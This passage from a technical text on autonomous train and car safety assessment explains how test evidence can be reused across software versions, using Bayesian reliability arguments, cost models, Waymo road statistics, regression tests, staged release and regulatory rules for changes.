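A new route leaves the component unchanged, so the old results keep some of their value. Suppose no kind of encounter is more than r times as frequent on the new line as on the old one, and a share s of the encounters on the new line is of a kind that the old line did not have. If the detector behaves the same way within each kind of encounter, then

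p_new ≤ r × p_old + s.

With r = 2 and s = 0.5 per cent, a limit of 1 per cent on the old line becomes 2.5 per cent on the new one. To claim 1 per cent on the new line without further tests, the applicant needs a limit of 0.25 per cent on the old line, which takes about 1,200 encounters instead of 299. Testing the new kinds of encounter separately is usually cheaper.

A new product can invalidate old results even if it uses the same detector. A train with a longer stopping distance must detect obstacles earlier, so past encounters no longer count as passed if the detector reported the obstacle too late for this train.

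### Running a new version on old recordings

An obstacle detector in a test does not influence what its camera sees. An assessor can therefore get results for each new version by running it on the recordings from the first campaign. This takes computing time but requires no train, crew or new labelling.

An assessor can test a new version's perception on a recording of the old version's drive, but needs a simulator or a road to test its driving. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, its camera will from then on see images that the recording does not contain.

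Reusing test cases requires a larger hidden set from the start. If the assessor reports only "pass" or "fail", about 990 encounters are enough to test whether each of ten successive versions has a miss probability of at most 1 per cent, whatever the pattern of results, compared with 2,990 for ten separate tests. The recordings also become outdated as clothing, vehicles and vegetation change, so the assessor has to replace some of them.

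### The cost of many versions

Let C be the cost of the first test campaign, V the number of versions, f the share of the evidence that carries over to each new version, and N the number of units sold. Testing then costs

C × (1 + (V − 1)(1 − f)) / N

per unit. A design route has a high fixed cost D and a lower cost d for each change, which gives

(D + (V − 1) × d) / N.

The inputs in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison.

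| | Train series | Car fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold, N | 50 | 1 million |
| Versions, V | 10 | 30 |
| First test campaign, C | €10 million | €200 million |
| Design route, fixed cost D | €30 million | €1 billion |
| Design route, cost per change d | €1 million | €10 million |
| **Cost per unit** | | |
| Testing, nothing carries over | €2 million | €6,000 |
| Testing, half carries over | €1.1 million | €3,100 |
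| Testing, 90% carries over | €380,000 | €780 |
| Design route | €780,000 | €1,290 |

With a single version, testing is far cheaper than the design route in both cases. The two routes cost the same when

V = 1 + (D − C) / (C(1 − f) − d).

If no evidence carries over from one version to the next, the design route is cheaper than testing from the fourth version of the train and the sixth version of the car. If half carries over, it is cheaper from the seventh version of the train and the tenth version of the car. If 90 per cent carries over, it never becomes cheaper for the train, and becomes cheaper for the car only after 81 versions. For the planned number of versions, testing is cheaper if more than 68 per cent of the evidence carries over for the train, or more than 81 per cent for the car.

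The number of units does not appear in the break-even formula, so a large fleet makes both routes affordable without changing which is cheaper. If buyers will pay at most €500,000 per train for the safety evidence, the manufacturer must sell at least 200 trains to afford repeating every campaign in full.

If cost is proportional to the number of encounters, reusing a hidden set of 990 encounters for ten versions gives an f of about 0.74, which is just enough to make testing cheaper for the train. A version with a different camera would have an f close to zero.

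The design route is most likely to keep the cost of each change low when the safety claim rests on a proven checker, because engineers can retrain the network behind it without redoing the proof. A checker that they have only tested needs new tests when the network changes. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it monitors. A retrained network may make fewer errors overall but more of the kind that the monitor misses.

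Collecting evidence from service also takes time. A fleet of 50 trains that runs each version for a year collects slightly fewer hours than SIL 1 requires. A taxi fleet that drives 160,000 hours a week and changes its software monthly collects about 690,000 hours per version, which is enough for SIL 1 but less than a quarter of what SIL 2 requires.

### When the new version is thought to be better

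Developers change a system because they expect to improve it, so ignoring the old system's record seems wasteful. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much an assessor may conclude from that record when the new system does the same job in the same environment. The assessor states a confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one, and a limit on the old system's failure probability. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the highest expected failure probability for the new system that these beliefs allow.

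In the table, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

| Demands the new system has handled without failure | Worst case if c = 90% | Worst case if c = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The figure of 0.111 is so high because the two beliefs together guarantee only an 89 per cent probability that the new system is good. For the remaining 11 per cent, they don't rule out a system that fails every time. Ten successful demands make such a system very unlikely.

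But the worst case never falls below one in 1,000, however long the test, because under these beliefs the old system could be exactly at its limit and the new one exactly as good as the old. The old system's record therefore helps most at the beginning, when the new system has few tests of its own.

The limit disappears if the assessor also believes the old system may be perfect. If the assessor gives this a probability of 50 per cent and c is 90 per cent, 10,000 demands lower the worst case to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor might believe this of a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but not of a vision network.

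Assessors might instead treat the new system as another copy of the old one and use the old system's distribution of failure probabilities as the prior. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is optimistic, even if the assessors are certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average. After 100,000 demands without a failure, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the new system. The worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, almost three times as high.

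The reason is that an improvement can make a system's faults harder to find. If the old system was poor, the new one may be only mediocre, and testing can take much longer to expose a mediocre system than a poor one. The shortcut gives too little weight to this possibility.

When an improvement is uncertain, the assessment can require more testing than a classical test, which uses no prior. With the same earlier system and c = 90 per cent, the expected failure probability falls to 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ after 100,000 demands. A classical test supports that value as an upper limit, at 99 per cent confidence, after about 40,400.

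The calculation depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has stated this belief as a number. They suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value for an ordinary bug fix, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Adding a monitor to an otherwise unchanged system could justify a higher value. For machine learning, Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs may make the failure probability rise and fall without lasting improvement.

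Salako and Muhammad mention later work that extends these results to autonomous vehicles that change while in service. One extension also uses prior confidence that the vehicle has no faults, which helps when little data has been collected since the change.

### The same car in another season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to a car that stays the same while its environment changes. The car has driven in a city in autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 scenarios in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of driving in the colder half of the year and 9 per cent in the warmer half, so the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car fails no more often in the warmer half than in the colder half. The assessor is also 80 per cent sure, for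 each half, that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios.

With 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the published confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9 per cent, and further winter driving adds little. In this example, 1,000 old winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones. If a full campaign for each season had 1,000 scenarios, f would be about 0.12, which is far too low to avoid most of the cost of a new campaign.

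The published confidence is too high for a worst case, because the stated beliefs also allow the following combination:

| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

Bayes' rule then gives 82.7 per cent without the winter record and 84.7 per cent with it. The 1,000 winter scenarios now replace about 160 summer ones, roughly the same rate as before. But the benefit reverses instead of levelling off as the winter record grows. With 10,000 winter scenarios, the confidence falls to about 76 per cent, lower than with no winter record, because a very long record without failures in winter makes it more probable that the car is perfect in winter but too unreliable in summer.

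An assessor can avoid this result by stating more realistic beliefs, such as a lowest possible failure probability in winter. The belief about the seasons also needs better evidence than the share of difficult situations. Summer has less rain and darkness, but it may have more children near the road and more plants that hide them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself to future work, so their method does not yet cover a retrained network.

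### Mileage pooled across releases

Operators of driverless cars change their software while they collect mileage. Zhao and colleagues examined what such a record can show, using 51 months of Waymo's road tests in California. Waymo reported 528 disengagements, moments when control passed from the car to the human driver. Because it reported only monthly totals, the researchers spread the disengagements at random within each month and repeated this to see whether the random placement affected the results.

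Researchers fitted eight reliability growth models to predict the distance to the next disengagement. The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers corrected each model using its own past errors, which brought most of the predictions closer together. At the end of the period, the best estimate was an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

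Such a forecast helps a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues reject it as proof of safety, because a forecasting model that has been accurate so far can still be wrong about the latest change. An update may greatly increase the failure rate, and the forecast will not reflect this until failures occur. Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety, because drivers who come to trust the car may intervene less often, even when they should.

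The delay is much longer for serious crashes. Waymo has recorded 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 271 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. If a new release had ten times this rate and drove 16 million miles in four weeks, it would have 1.8 such crashes on average, and the overall rate would rise only from 1.1 to 1.7. The overall rate would still be 92 per cent below that of human drivers, although the new release's own rate would be only 48 per cent below it.

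Pooled mileage is some evidence of the company's ability to choose safe releases, because a series of bad ones would have shown up in the record. A claim about the current release needs a log that at least separates the versions. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores the software version and driving conditions with every decision, so that an assessor can select, for example, version 5.2 on dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second.

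Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras and four lidars, down from 29 and five in the fifth. The table gives the distance a new generation must drive to show from its own record, at 95 per cent confidence, that it crashes less often than human drivers. It uses the human crash rates from the earlier comparisons and assumes 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

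| Result on the road | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| At most two crashes with any reported injury | 1.7 million | 4 weeks |
| No crash with a serious or fatal injury | 14 million | 8 months |
| No fatal crash | 136 million | 6 years |

If the new generation matches Waymo's existing safety record, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing the first test. A company can therefore replace its evidence about ordinary injury crashes within weeks. For deaths, it has to rely on the old record and design evidence for years, possibly until the next generation arrives.

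### Regression tests

Many engineers would reply that a full repeat is unnecessary if the new version still does everything the old one did. They check this with regression tests, which run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. For an obstacle detector,

P(new version misses) ≤ P(old version misses) + P(new version misses what the old one detects).

If the new version misses none of m randomly chosen obstacles that the old one detected, then at 95 per cent confidence it misses at most 3/m of all such obstacles. With 1,000 obstacles this is 0.3 per cent, so an upper limit of 1 per cent on the old version's miss rate becomes 1.3 per cent for the new one.

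A regression test needs as many encounters as any other test for a failure probability of that size. Labelling takes less work because the old version has already found the obstacles in the recordings, so people only have to remove its false alarms and examine the differences between the versions. However, a regression test can never support a limit on the failure probability below the old version's, since it doesn't cover obstacles that the old version missed.

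Ordinary regression tests give no such limit, because they often consist of past failures and difficult cases rather than a random sample. They are good at showing that an old error has returned.

Small losses can also add up. If nine updates each pass a regression test with 1,000 obstacles against the previous version, the limit after the last update is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 per cent. Comparing every version with the first one keeps the limit at 1.3 per cent, or slightly more if the assessor corrects for the repeated tests. This is possible only while the first version can still process the recordings.

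### Staged release

Operators can also release a version to a few vehicles first. Suppose 5 per cent of a taxi fleet that drives 4 million miles a week uses a new version for two weeks. These cars would cover 400,000 miles and, at Waymo's present rate, have 0.27 injury crashes on average. If the operator withdraws the version after a second injury crash, it has a 75 per cent chance of withdrawing a version that is ten times worse and a 3 per cent chance of withdrawing one that is as good as before. But if only serious crashes become ten times as frequent, there is a 96 per cent chance that none occurs in those two weeks. Staged release would then limit the harm, because few cars use the version, but would probably not reveal the problem.

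Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly an operator may expand a fleet based on past operation. They define the confidence horizon as the period ahead for which the operator can be, for example, 95 per cent confident that no accident will happen. Their approach does not require proof of a failure rate over the whole life of the fleet.

The method starts with a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. Let k be the amount of future operation divided by the amount of past operation without an accident. If u is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past operation, the confidence in the future period is

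[P + (1 − P)u^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P)u].

Nobody knows u, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. For 95 per cent confidence, the operator needs these prior probabilities:

| Future operation compared with past operation | Required P |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |
| Ten times | 93% |

For short periods ahead, the required belief is well below 95 per cent, so the accident-free record provides part of the confidence. For long periods, the confidence comes almost entirely from the prior.

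The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet. With P = 92 per cent, one year without an accident supports five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about 1.45 more years if new vehicles join at a constant rate from the start. In another example, five vehicles run for two years, and the operator then adds ten every month. The horizon drops to about ten months before it grows again. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon stays above 15 months.

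Rushby and colleagues had suggested the same reasoning for aircraft. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but it is certified after about 1,000 test flights. This evidence only has to support the first six months of operation with few aircraft. Experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet.

The method assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold for small fleets with a fixed task, such as trucks in a mine or driverless metro trains. For cars on public roads, they expect it to hold only for short periods between updates. Past operation can still count after an update if someone shows convincingly that the update made nothing worse, which again requires evidence about c. A driverless regional train falls between these cases because its route and speed are known, but people and animals can get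 onto the track.

A single accident caused by the system proves that it has a fault, so confidence that it has none falls to zero. The paper also considers the weaker belief that the failure probability is very low, which works in a similar way for short periods. In one example, a decision maker is 80 per cent sure that test cars cause at most one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants 90 per cent confidence in operation without accidents. The tests use one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 car-months then support 39 more, or about 4.3 months with nine cars.

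The prior can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm from such an error, which is a good reason for staged release even where the formula does not apply.

### How rules treat changes

Several industries let applicants compare a new system with an old one. The US Food and Drug Administration allows many medical devices on the market if they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. French railway law requires that a change leave safety at least as high as before. Littlewood and colleagues note that nobody had formally defined such comparisons or studied what they imply for an assessment.

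The FDA has a procedure for changes to learned components in medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain and test, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer may make these changes without a new application, but it must still test every new version and show that it passes the agreed tests. The plan sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the new version, so the developers cannot choose a convenient one afterwards.

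For vehicle type approval, UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to have an approved process for managing software updates and to check before each release whether the update affects an approved system. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or issue a new one. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require a safety management system and in-service reports. None of these requirements specifies how much testing a retrained network needs.

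Regulation 402/2013 requires European railways to carry out its full risk assessment only for significant changes. A railway that judges a change insignificant must also consider the combined effect of recent changes it judged insignificant. This is a sensible protection against the gradual loss of safety that a chain of regression tests can miss.

The safe.trAIn project designed a process for producing the evidence again with each version. As Zeller and Schnitzer describe it, the process connects the development of the train and the network with the safety case. When developers change the data or the network, software repeats many of the measurements and adds the results to the safety case. An independent assessor must accept the safety case before the train goes into service, and the operator then monitors safety-relevant values.

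Automation reduces the cost per version, but people still have to interpret some measurements, such as three-dimensional charts of the data, and carry out the reviews. Field tests are also still necessary, either on a test track or with the detector running in the background during normal service.

Test runs on a working railway are the most expensive part of proving safety again. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report by Siemens Mobility, that such runs are possible only to a limited extent and with great effort. The project therefore planned its demonstration in a simulated environment and did not aim for a complete safety case. It also needed three extra months, partly because test data arrived late.

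A simulator makes tests easy to repeat, but the probability δ of a false pass depends on the component as well as the simulator, so the team has to measure δ again for each version. The team can reuse its recordings of real encounters if the sensors are the same, but it has to run the new version on both the real and the simulated images.
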